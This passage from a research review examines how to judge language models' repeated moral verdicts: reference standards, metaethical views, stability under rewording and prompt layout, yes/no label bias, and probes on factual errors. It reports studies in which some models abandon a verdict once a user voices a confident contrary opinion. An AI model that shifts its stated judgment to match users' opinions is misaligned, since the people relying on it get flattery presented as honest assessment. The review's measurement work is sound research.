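A researcher can record the share of people who give each verdict instead of choosing a winner. *Scruples* (2020), a collection of community judgments on 32,000 real-life anecdotes, takes this approach. It also includes pairs of actions for which five crowdworkers each picked the less ethical one. In one pair, all five judged it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Five votes are too few to measure a distribution well, since a 5–0 result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 45% of people choosing the other action.

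Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with the distribution of forum comments on 1,618 dilemmas. They had a language model rewrite the posts, so that the models under test would be less likely to recognise them, and then sampled each model as many times as there were human judgments, about 32 per dilemma on average. They measured the gap between the two as

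Δ = |P_human − P_model|

where each P is the share of "acceptable" verdicts. If 97% of people call the break-in wrong, a well-matched model should do so on about 29 of 30 draws. If people divide evenly over the dying mother, a 15–15 split has a gap of 0 and is not an error at all. Thirty identical verdicts have a gap of 0.5, the largest possible for that question.

The best single models, from the GPT family, had an average gap of 0.25. The gap was small where at least 90% of commenters agreed, and rose to about 0.34 where they were almost evenly divided. Chance explains some of this, because samples of 32 from people and model would differ by about 0.10 on average even if both were split 50–50. But chance doesn't explain most of the gap, and Russo and colleagues found that the models often gave one dominant verdict on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable". *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a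 study of how models choose between transplant patients, likewise found that models may look aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones.

A model's verdicts may also split on questions that people agree about. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty of three models from 2020 could distinguish about 1,000 contentious forum posts from uncontroversial ones. The AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.69, not far above the chance level of 0.5. Newer models may do better, but a 15–15 split is not in itself evidence that people disagree.

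Matching the distribution of people's views seems a sensible goal for a model that stands in for a population, as in a simulated opinion poll. It is harder to defend for a model that gives advice. Someone who asks about a dying parent usually asks once, and if the model's 30 answers split 15–15, the verdict that person gets depends on chance. If 10% of people hold a prejudice, a perfect match would also require the model to repeat it in 3 of 30 answers.

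### The model's own verdict

Another option is to compare a model with itself. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva do this because they consider correctness undefined in normative judgment, so they cannot treat a changed verdict as variation around a true answer. They asked each model about the original post three times, used its most common verdict as the reference, and checked whether editing the post changed the verdict. They excluded 40 scenarios in which all three answers differed.

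Using a model's most common verdict over three runs as the reference makes sense when the aim is to measure change. If a model usually says that helping the dying mother is acceptable, but says that it is wrong when the same facts appear in the third person, a researcher can record the change without deciding which verdict is right. Three runs give only a rough reference, though. If a model choosing between two verdicts gives one of them 60% of the time, the other will be the most common in 35% of sets of three runs.

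A model's own majority answer cannot be the standard of correctness. At least 15 of 30 answers always match the majority, so no item could count as mostly or consistently wrong. A model that called the break-in acceptable every time would count as always right.

Using a model's considered verdict as the standard, meaning the one it reaches after weighing the arguments at length, would at least allow for mistakes. If a model answered "acceptable" in 27 of 30 quick replies but "wrong" whenever it reasoned carefully, its quick replies would be mostly incorrect by its own standard. However, it is hard to decide which procedure counts as careful. As the previous section described, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed more than a fifth of verdicts, but that result doesn't show which order led to better ones.

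Models seem to return to their usual verdict when something makes them reconsider. Huang and Zhang took one of a model's rarer verdicts, placed it in the conversation as the model's earlier answer, and had a user express the opposite opinion fairly confidently. In nine of ten models, the remark raised the rate of switching back to the usual verdict by 33 to 77 percentage points. Huang and Zhang attribute most of this increase to the model's tendency to return to its own distribution of verdicts, rather than to deference to the user. The usual verdict is therefore probably not just an accident of sampling, but a model can return to a bad verdict as reliably as to a good one.

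### No reference verdict

Huang and Zhang took their moral vignettes from ETHICS but did not treat its labels as ground truth. They sorted the items by u, their measure of how evenly the draws split, and recorded how far the stated verdict moved under pressure. To test whether pressure made answers worse, they used separate arithmetic problems, which have correct answers.

Without a reference verdict, the five types reduce to a scale from unanimous to evenly split. This is the safest choice for the dying mother case, since a researcher can report that a model's answers are split without taking a side. It discards too much information in the break-in case, where a model that always answers "acceptable" would be recorded only as unanimous, though almost everyone would regard it as defective.

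The next table applies each reference to the tally from the start of this section, 27 "acceptable" and 3 "wrong". It assumes that 55% of people find the act acceptable and that a large vote reflects this, but that two of the three annotators happen to be in the minority. It also assumes that the model answers "wrong" after reasoning at length.

| Reference | Value in this example | Result for 27 "acceptable", 3 "wrong" |
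|---|---|---|
| Annotator consensus | "Wrong" | Mostly wrong (3 matches) |
| Community vote | "Acceptable" | Mostly right (27 matches) |
| Full human distribution | 55% "acceptable" | Gap of 0.35; the model is too one-sided |
| Model's own majority | "Acceptable" | Mostly right (27 matches) |
| Model's considered verdict | "Wrong" | Mostly wrong (3 matches) |
| None | None | Split, but far from even (u = 0.2) |

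A study that reports a share of "mostly wrong" moral verdicts therefore needs to specify its reference. Publishing the tallies also helps, so that readers who prefer another reference can re-sort the items.

### Reasonable verdicts instead of correct ones

Snoswell and colleagues would use ground truth only for extreme cases. They argue that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, and that researchers should judge models by whether they are reasonable, as people judge one another. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar situations consistently, and makes only reasonable mistakes. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable and 28 assessed consistency.

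For the break-in, the acceptable range presumably contains only "wrong", so the error types still apply. For the dying mother, it probably contains both verdicts, so thirty identical answers are not an error, whichever verdict they give. A 15–15 split is a fault because the model treats the same case differently from one draw to the next. Judged against the human distribution instead, the split would be a perfect match and the unanimous answers would be the failure. Consistency seems the better test for a model that gives advice, since people need to be able to predict how it will respond.

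Someone still has to decide which views fall within the range, so the dispute over labels could become a dispute over the range's limits. But the limits should be easier to agree on than the labels. Two people who disagree about assisted dying can each accept the other's view as reasonable, and both can reject the view that burglary is fine.

Asking for adequate reasons also exposes problems that verdicts alone don't show. In one item that Machidon and colleagues discuss, a person asks whether drivers are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and another replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all seven models rejected the excuse. Two annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. The models matched the reference verdict but seem to have judged the theft rather than the excuse. Stated reasons are also limited evidence,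 and Snoswell and colleagues found no paper that tested whether a model's justifications were the real basis of its verdicts.

### When people change their answers

Using any of the human references means assuming that a person who gives a verdict today would give the same one next week. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested this assumption in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), using choices about kidney transplants. Participants saw two hypothetical patients and decided which should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, years of life to be gained and past violent crimes.

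The study had five sessions, with up to three days between them and 60 choices in each. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the patients to make repeats harder to recognise. Anyone who finished all five sessions answered each of these six comparisons ten times, which makes this a human version of repeated sampling.

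Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 of them who completed at least three sessions, including 132 who completed all five. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers least when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and more often when the facts were more mixed. People also disagreed with one another more on the comparisons where they changed their own answers more often. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier and smaller study of the same kind of choice, found the same pattern. A human reference is therefore least reliable on the questions where people disagree most.

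Suppose three annotators all lean towards the same verdict, but each gives the opposite one 20% of the time. If their lapses are independent, the majority label will be the opposite of their usual verdict in 10% of cases. If each lapses only 6% of the time, this falls to 1%. The ETHICS rule keeps a short scenario only if at least four of five people agree. Even at the 20% lapse rate, it would let through a reversed label less than 1% of the time, though it would also discard about a quarter of the scenarios.

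People sorted by the same method as models would not all look decisive, either. Someone who departs from their usual answer 6% of the time would give the same answer all 30 times in only 16% of runs. A survey that asks each person once cannot distinguish disagreement between people from wavering within each person. It would give the same 50–50 result whether half the population always chose one patient and half the other, or everyone changed their mind from day to day. A model that splits 15–15 resembles a person who wavers, not a member of a divided population whose own answer is fixed.

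Some of the changes may be improvements. Keswani and colleagues found that participants with steady answers came to rely more heavily on the fact that mattered most to them. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, which would make their earlier answers the better reference, or they may have worked out what they thought, which would favor the later ones. The choices alone don't show which, and the paper leaves open whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or something else. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices over about a week, so the rates may differ for doctors, in decisions about real patients or over longer periods.

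### Realists, relativists and expressivists

Philosophers disagree about whether a moral verdict can be incorrect at all, and "consistently wrong" means something different on each view. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that a moral benchmark tacitly assumes that there are moral facts (moral realism) and that people can know them. The paper concludes that if realism is false, benchmarking ethics is impossible because there is no ground truth to compare a model with.

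For a realist, a model is consistently wrong about the break-in if it never gives the true verdict in 30 draws. Annotators' labels are evidence of the true verdict, but the annotators may all be mistaken, as majorities that accepted slavery were. A model can therefore be right every time on an item where the labels mark it as consistently wrong. Realists can also hold that some questions have no single right answer. The same paper cites an argument that moral dilemmas lack one by design, in which case neither verdict on the dying mother would be an error.

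Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a society or a person. On this view, a researcher who calls a model "consistently wrong" must also say by whose standards. If Indian and American annotators really do judge a vignette differently, a model that gives the same answer 30 times can be right every time by one group's standards and consistently wrong by the other's. This suggests that benchmarks can still identify wrong verdicts without moral realism, but only relative to named standards. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin similarly endorse the claim that ethical benchmarks make sense only relative to stated values and contexts.

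Expressivists think a moral statement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. On the simplest version of this view, a verdict is no more true or false than a cheer, and "consistently wrong" can mean only that a model's verdicts always clash with someone's attitudes. Many expressivists still allow people to call moral claims true or false, as a way of endorsing or rejecting them. On this version, a researcher who says a model is consistently wrong about the break-in is making her own moral judgment. She can report what the annotators thought without making one, and their agreement doesn't commit her to sharing their view.

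## Which patterns appear when models judge moral questions

Several research groups have asked a model the same moral question many times. Most of them measured how steady the verdicts were without comparing them to a reference verdict. Their results show how often a model's verdicts are unanimous or divided, but usually not whether the unanimous ones are right or wrong.

### Everyday vignettes and forum posts

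On most ETHICS vignettes, a model gives the same verdict every time. Huang and Zhang asked recent Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models for a verdict 21 times each on 240 commonsense vignettes. Depending on the model, all 21 verdicts agreed on 175 to 223 vignettes, or 73% to 93%. Nearly even splits were rare, at least for Claude Sonnet 5, which gave its less common verdict four or more times on only ten vignettes.

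The prompt lists the two possible verdicts, so their order could have produced some of this agreement. To check, the researchers drew 12 more answers per vignette with the order reversed. All 33 answers agreed in 82.7% of model-vignette pairs, and listing a verdict first made it only about 2 percentage points more frequent.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for moral questions in general, because ETHICS leaves out vignettes that divided its annotators. Any two models tend to agree closely on which of the remaining vignettes describe something wrong, with a typical correlation of 0.92 between their shares of "wrong" verdicts. But the vignettes that get mixed verdicts from each model overlap only weakly (a correlation of 0.25), so a split often reflects something about the model as well as the vignette.

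Models were fairly steady on the forum posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected, even though many of the posts describe contested conflicts. For each model, the researchers report how often three runs agreed across all 2,939 posts, and the average normalized entropy of 15 draws on each of 200 posts. These figures limit what the share of posts of each type could be, but don't give the exact share.

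A single dissenting verdict in 15 gives a normalized entropy of 0.15, and any larger split gives more. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, so its verdicts must have been unanimous on at least 71% of the posts. If a model is equally likely to give either of two verdicts, three runs will disagree 75% of the time. GPT-4.1's three runs disagreed on 3.9% of posts, so it can have been evenly split on no more than about 5%.

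| Model | Three runs agree | Mean normalized entropy | Unanimous over 15 draws, at least | Evenly split, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.1% | 0.043 | 71% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.8% | 0.055 | 63% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 90.2% | 0.093 | 38% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 86.6% | 0.157 | No limit | 18% |

The low sampling temperature probably explains some of this steadiness.

### Dilemmas

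When Scherrer and colleagues tested models from 2023 on MoralChoice, the models mostly agreed with people in the low-ambiguity scenarios and were often uncertain in the high-ambiguity ones. Later models are more decisive. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios to 22 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1. In one scenario, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Like Scherrer and colleagues, Sauter and Schirmer sampled 60 answers per scenario, spread over six versions of the question.

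For 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of choosing the action that breaks a moral rule, such as killing the leader, was below 0.5. For newer models it tended to be below 0.25, which means they broke the rule in fewer than 15 of 60 answers on at least half of the dilemmas. A divided tally might come from differences in wording rather than from chance, but a tally close to 0 or 60 occurs only when a model gives almost the same answer across both repeated samples and different wordings.

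Decisions about patients show a similar but weaker concentration. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models cases in which two people need the same kidney and are alike except that patient B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or eats badly. The models rated how responsible patient B was for the behaviour, the illness and missing out on the transplant. Seven models ran both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 configurations, and each configuration ran in ten separate sessions per condition at a temperature of 1.

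When the models answered each question ten times on a five-point scale, the most common rating made up a median of 63% to 84% of the answers across configurations, depending on the question. The models were most consistent on whether patient B was responsible for the behaviour itself. These figures understate agreement on two-way verdicts because the scale treats "yes" and "definitely yes" as different answers.

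Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, avoided sampling altogether. They gave 32 open models of up to 70 billion parameters a set of 9,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The researchers started each reply with the word "Case" and read off the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token. If p is the probability of the model's preferred choice, their measure of confidence is

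(2p − 1)²

Confidence is 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty. A model with a confidence of 0.25 makes its preferred choice with probability p = 0.75, so it would make that choice in about 22 or 23 of 30 samples.

Confidence differed more between models than between kinds of dilemma. Most of Google's Gemma models were confident about nearly everything, while Meta's Llama models tended to be less confident. In the large online survey that the scenarios are based on, people strongly preferred to save more lives but were far less certain whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the models, by contrast, were about equally confident about both. These models are fairly small and had to answer immediately, so the confidence of stronger models that reason first may better reflect how difficult a dilemma is.

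A model's repeated verdicts mostly agree on clear cases and seem to split more often on contested ones. This comparison across studies is rough because they used different models, temperatures and numbers of draws. Only the 2023 MoralChoice study compared clear and ambiguous scenarios within one design. Unanimity is weak evidence that a case is clear, because the newer models in Sauter and Schirmer's study often lean heavily to one side on dilemmas written to have no clearly better answer.

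### How many unanimous verdicts are wrong

None of these studies reports how often a unanimous verdict contradicts the reference. Huang and Zhang could have compared their tallies with the ETHICS labels but chose not to.

A calculation can still show what their tallies allow. It needs one assumption, which is purely for illustration: that a model matches the label on 90% of all its draws. The other 10% of draws are wrong, which is as many as 24 of the 240 vignettes would produce if the model got them wrong every time. Some of these wrong draws come from vignettes with divided verdicts. If there are D of those, each has at least 1 wrong draw in 21 and at most 20. The number of consistently wrong vignettes, W, must therefore satisfy

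24 − (20/21)D ≤ W ≤ 24 − (1/21)D

The steadiest model has 223 unanimous vignettes and 17 divided ones, and between 8 and 23 of the unanimous ones are consistently wrong. At the same accuracy, the least steady model has 175 unanimous vignettes and 65 divided ones, and between 0 and 20 are consistently wrong. If the steadiest model matched the label half the time on its divided vignettes, about 15 or 16 vignettes would be consistently wrong, accounting for nearly two thirds of its wrong draws.

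The lower limit depends heavily on the assumed accuracy. At 95% instead of 90%, the steadiest model could also have no consistently wrong vignettes.

The kidney study comes closer to a direct answer because it compares the models with people. In some of its conditions, the models had to give the kidney to patient A, give it to patient B or choose at random. In the original experiment with people, 67.6% of participants chose patient A, who had no harmful habit. The models chose at random in 82.6% of trials, so they agreed with the human majority in at most 17.4%.

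If patient A is the reference verdict throughout, a model is mostly or consistently wrong on a condition when it matches that verdict in fewer than five of ten sessions. At most 35% of the combinations of model configuration and condition can reach five matches, because otherwise the overall match rate would exceed 17.4%. The model is therefore mostly or consistently wrong in at least 65% of the combinations.

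It may not deserve that description. Nearly a third of the human participants did not choose patient A either, and many people would defend a lottery as the fairest way to allocate the kidney. The models also considered it more unfair than people did to decide based on patient B's behaviour, rating it 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. Extended reasoning, if anything, made random choices more common. This looks like a stable disagreement with the public about whether behaviour should count.

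Sauter and Schirmer also compared models with people on a smaller scale, surveying 132 people about 20 dilemmas. They classed each dilemma by whether people mostly kept the rule, mostly broke it or were divided, with cut-offs at 40% and 60%, and sorted the models' answers the same way. The best-matching model from each provider agreed with people on only 35% to 65% of the dilemmas. A mismatch is not necessarily a wrong verdict, because mismatches include dilemmas on which the model was decisive and people were divided.

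### The same conflict in different words

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited posts and found that wording can affect models' verdicts. Small edits, such as deleting a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about what one would expect from repetition alone. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. On 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict held under the small edits but changed with the point of view.

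Two reviewers read 100 of the edited posts and agreed that each kept its original central conflict. But the retellings also removed the forum's own vocabulary, and their prompts differed to match. Some of the 24.3% may therefore come from the change of format rather than the change of narrator.

Changing a single sentence can change a model's verdict. In the post about Earl Grey, three of the four models at first blamed no one. The researchers then replaced the poster's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." They meant this to help the poster, but all three models switched to blaming the poster.

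Edits changed the verdict most often on posts where repeated draws already disagreed. The researchers measured entropy on 14 of the 15 draws and used the remaining one as the starting verdict, so that no draw counted toward both. The correlation between a post's entropy and how often edits changed its verdict was between 0.23 and 0.49, depending on the model (the abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71). Even at an entropy of 0.05, where nearly every draw agrees, their statistical model predicts that 15% to 25% of edits will change the verdict, compared with 35% to 55% at 0.4.

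Changing only the instructions can also change the verdict. The next table shows how often this happens for each model, alongside how often the verdict changes when repeating the same prompt.

| Model | Any disagreement in three identical runs | Explanation before verdict | Instructions in system message | Post only, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
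| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

The column for identical runs is not directly comparable with the others. It counts a post if any of the three runs differed, which happens more often than a difference between two given runs (about 6% of posts). It also covers all 2,939 posts, while the other columns cover 100 posts that the researchers chose so that four verdicts were equally common. That choice makes the verdicts look less stable, because the models' most common and steadiest verdict, blaming the other party, makes up 56% of all verdicts but only a quarter of the balanced sample.

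The imbalance seems too small to explain the gap. If verdicts blaming the other party never varied between runs, and all the disagreement were spread evenly over the rest, repetition would change about 10% of verdicts in the balanced sample. That is still less than half of the 22.5% that changed when the instructions moved to the system message.

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model under repetition but changed the most (39%) when the instructions moved to the system message. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with itself slightly more often under repetition but changed much less after the move (11%). With 100 posts per model, chance could shift each figure by up to about 10 percentage points, far too little to explain the difference. Consistency under repetition is evidently a poor guide to consistency under other instructions.

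The 55% in the last column includes replies that gave no verdict and some noise from turning free-text advice into verdicts. But much of the change was toward blaming the poster less. The share of verdicts that blamed the poster alone fell from 38.2% with the standard prompt to 9.2% when the prompt contained only the post. A model might therefore blame someone in all 15 of 15 forced choices but not in an ordinary conversation.

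Research on AI debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, has also tested rewording. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) needed to know what four models believed before the debates began. They collected 300 questions without settled answers, most of them from MoralChoice. One asks whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers took each model's most common answer in five runs, then rephrased the question and discarded it if any model changed its answer.

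Only 145 of the 300 questions survived. For 155 to fail, the average model must have changed its answer on at least 13% of the 300, and more if the models often changed on the same ones. Carro and colleagues also report almost no variation when they repeated a question six times, with an average entropy of 0.01 to 0.02 out of a maximum of 1.10. However, these averages appear to cover only the 145 surviving questions. GPT-4o's figure, for example, matches four questions out of 145 with one dissenting answer each, but doesn't match any whole number of such questions out of 300. The discarded questions may have been less steady even before rewording, so the averages don't show that verdicts on all 300 were steady under repetition.

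A user's opinion can also overturn a unanimous verdict. When Huang and Zhang replayed one of Claude Sonnet 5's 21 "acceptable" answers about the open wound and added that the user was fairly confident the action was wrong, the model's final verdict became "wrong". Adding this opinion raised Sonnet 5's rate of switching by 17.5 percentage points across all the vignettes on which it had been unanimous, and by 92 points on the ten where it had been closest to an even split. Claude Opus 5 did not switch detectably on either kind of vignette.

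Some changes of verdict are appropriate, because new information can matter morally. Sauter and Schirmer added one morally relevant detail at a time, such as making the hostages the reader's own family or mentioning that killing the gang's leader would prevent further crimes. This typically made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and people shifted by 8 to 12 points. A change of verdict is a clearer sign of a problem when only the question's layout or phrasing has changed.

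### Yes/no questions and the order of options

The clearest examples come from yes/no questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* covers 20 established dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others, and 23 configurations of ten recent models. Some prompts ask whether the model approves of an action and others whether it opposes the same action. A model with a settled view should say yes to one and no to the other. The study measures departures from this with

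b = P(yes, when asked "approve?") + P(yes, when asked "oppose?") − 1

The value is 0 for a model with a settled view, 1 for one that always answers yes and −1 for one that always answers no.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had an average b of −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no". Its probabilities of answering yes to approving and yes to opposing therefore added up to only 0.09, so it nearly always answered no to both. Some of its replies were unreadable, so the exact figure is less certain, but the direction is clear.

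Repeated sampling would not reveal this problem. Suppose the reference verdict for a dilemma is that the action is acceptable. A model like this could answer no all 30 times when asked whether it approves of the action, and all 30 times when asked whether it opposes the action. It would be consistently wrong on the first question and always right on the second, but neither result would be much evidence of what it would advise.

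A model might say no because it favours the word or because of where the word appears on the page. Reversing the order separates these two influences. If w is the pull of the word "yes" and s is the pull of the option listed first, then

b = w + s when "yes" is first, and b = w − s when "no" is first

Sonnet 4.5 avoided the word "yes" (w = −0.70) and favoured whichever option came last (s = −0.21). Listing "no" first would therefore reduce the bias to −0.49. Averaging over both orders cancels the effect of position but not the effect of the word.

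Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral letters revealed another tendency, to affirm whatever the question proposes. GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, had a b of only −0.08 on the yes/no questions, so it would have passed the usual check. With the letters A and B, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, which corresponds to giving the verdict the question proposed about 71% of the time, whether the question asked about approval or opposition. The tendency persisted with other pairs of labels. A reluctance to use the word "yes" may have hidden it in the yes/no version.

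These biases are largest when a model is close to undecided and disappear on dilemmas where it has a firm view. This fits Huang and Zhang's results for ETHICS, where most verdicts are firm. They used the same measure, with "wrong" and "acceptable" in place of "approve" and "oppose", and no model exceeded 0.066 in either direction before any pushback from a user. The question's format should therefore matter less for the break-in dilemma than for the one about the dying mother.

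A preference for one label may also explain a surprising result in the study of self-driving cars. Kwon and colleagues randomly switched off 5% or 10% of the connections in each model's attention mechanism, which determines how much weight each token gives to the others. At 10%, most of the models' choices moved closer to human preferences. Kwon and colleagues link this to lower confidence. But the models' average uncertainty about individual scenarios stayed about the same, while their choices overall became more evenly divided between "1" and "2". If the scenarios listed the two groups in random order, an unbiased model should choose each number about half the time. In that case, the improvement may have come largely from a weaker preference for one of the numbers.

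Extended reasoning helps some models with yes/no questions. It moved Sonnet 4.5's b 0.70 closer to 0. GPT-5.6 Luna's b barely changed, although the model's tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22. A more reliable method is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model record it. In the yes/no study, 97.5% of such replies committed to one course of action. Two judge models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and never recorded opposite decisions. The results also correlated well (about 0.87) with ratings on a scale, which don't require a yes or no.

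If a study has to use yes/no questions, it needs four versions of each dilemma to ask about both approval and opposition in both orders. At 30 draws per version, that is 120 calls per dilemma. The four tallies should be kept separate, because pooling them would make a model that always answers no appear to flip between verdicts.

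## How probe accuracy differs between error types on factual questions

Factual questions have agreed answers, so researchers can sort a model's errors without first deciding whose judgment to treat as correct. Most of the evidence on how probes handle different error patterns therefore comes from trivia, science questions and arithmetic. This evidence comes from three different tests, and a probe can do well on one and badly on another.

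In 30 samples, Mistral-7b-instruct named a Welsh town as Caerleon 29 times and as Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. Orgad and colleagues used three tests to see what a probe can read from such answers. In type prediction, the probe reads the activation behind one answer and predicts the pattern that 30 samples would show. In error detection, it scores how likely one answer, such as "Caerleon", is to be wrong. In answer selection, it scores all 30 answers and the researcher keeps the one with the best score, which for this question was Blaenavon.

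A probe can predict the error type without any information about which answer is correct, for instance by detecting that the question is obscure. Researchers usually score error detection across many questions, so a probe can score well by separating easy questions from hard ones. Only answer selection depends entirely on ranking answers to the same question.

### Predicting the type

To predict the type, Orgad and colleagues trained one probe for each type on the activation from the greedy answer. They used four models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are now several generations old. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and uses the original names of the types.

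| Type | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Two professions (Winobias) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0.85–0.88 | No entries |
| Consistently correct | 0.81–0.88 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Consistently incorrect | 0.59–0.67 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Two competing | 0.61–0.68 | 0.58–0.88 |
| Many answers | 0.84–0.90 | No entries |

On trivia, the probes were good at identifying questions that the model usually gets right and questions on which its answers vary widely. They were much worse at identifying questions on which it repeats the same wrong answer. This is plausibly because a model's activations look much the same when it repeats a wrong answer as when it repeats a right one.

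Winobias has only two possible answers, which makes the higher scores for "consistently incorrect" less impressive. Nearly every sentence is either consistently correct or consistently incorrect, so a probe that recognises one type almost automatically recognises the other. The two scores differ by no more than 0.01 in three of the four models. With two-way moral verdicts, a high score for "consistently incorrect" would likewise show that the probe can tell which items the model tends to get wrong, but not that it can tell a steady error from a split between the two answers. The "two competing" row is better evidence on that, and its scores range from barely above chance to 0.88 depending on the model.

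### Picking the best of 30 answers

Orgad and colleagues compared the probe's choice of answer with the greedy answer, a random draw from the 30 samples and a majority vote. The next table shows how often each method was correct for Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA.

| Type | Greedy | Random draw | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mostly right | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
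| Two competing | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Mostly wrong | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Consistently wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Many answers, correct one appears | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Many answers, none correct | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All questions | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Many of these numbers follow from the definitions. A majority vote scores 0 on mostly wrong questions because the same wrong answer makes up at least half the samples. When no sample is correct, every method that picks from the samples scores 0, so the probe's 0 on consistently wrong questions is not evidence that the model's activations lack the right answer. Testing that would require adding the correct answer to the samples the probe chooses from. The greedy answer is generated separately, so it can occasionally be right even when every sample is wrong.

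The probe's gains over the greedy answer were largest where the model had no steady preference for the right answer, at 42 points on mostly wrong questions and 46 points on questions with two competing answers. Orgad and colleagues stress these gains, but the probe was still less accurate on both types than on mostly right questions. It was right on 89% of mostly right questions, 78% of those with two competing answers and 53% of mostly wrong ones.

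On mostly right questions, the majority vote is almost perfect by definition, so the probe can hardly beat it, and here it scored 10 points lower. Whether the probe helps overall depends on how common each type of question is. For the base version of Mistral-7b, which has not been trained to follow instructions, the probe scored 0.62 over all questions, against 0.65 for the majority vote and 0.63 for the greedy answer. It scored 27 points higher than the majority vote on mostly wrong questions and 9 points lower on mostly right ones. Leaving the other types aside, these differences cancel out when mostly right questions are three times as common as mostly wrong ones.

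Using a probe to choose among sampled answers also changes nothing when all the samples agree. On the ETHICS vignettes that Huang and Zhang sampled, the least steady model's verdicts varied on 27%, so a probe could have changed the result on at most that share for any model.

### When there are only two answers

Winobias is the closest factual analogue to a two-way moral verdict because each sentence names two professions. The results below are for answer selection. One row has gaps because Orgad and colleagues left out error types with fewer than 30 test items.

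| Model | Mostly wrong: random draw | Mostly wrong: probe | Two competing: random draw | Two competing: probe | Mostly right: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.20 | 0.54 | – | – | 0.89 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

On mostly wrong items, the probe's accuracy is 0.54 to 0.70, compared with 0.15 to 0.30 for a random draw. Its lead over a coin toss is smaller, though the paper doesn't make this comparison. Both professions appear among the samples of a mostly wrong item, so a coin toss between them, ignoring how often each came up, would be right half the time. The probe beats that by 0.04 to 0.20. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the lead of 0.04 is smaller than the reported margin of 0.067, so that probe may have done no better than a coin toss.

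The probe's advantage is clearer when the two answers compete. It was right 83% to 86% of the time, compared with roughly half the time for a random draw or a coin toss.

The selection rule may make the probe less accurate on mostly wrong items because it keeps only the highest-scoring sample. If a wrong answer appears 27 times and the right answer 3 times, the wrong answer has nine times as many chances to get a high score by luck. Suppose a probe scores a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time, and its errors are independent and follow a bell curve. It would pick the right answer from these 30 samples only 43% of the time. Choosing the answer with the higher average score would raise that to about 95%. Real scores for repeats of the same answer are not independent, so the real improvement must be smaller, but averaging seems the better rule for two-way verdicts.

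The results also suggest that the probe's output partly depends on the model's usual answer. A probe that always matched that answer would score 1 on mostly right items and 0 on mostly wrong ones, while a probe unaffected by it might be expected to do equally well on both. The actual scores, around 0.9 and 0.65, fall between these two cases. Some of the gap may arise because mostly right items are easier.

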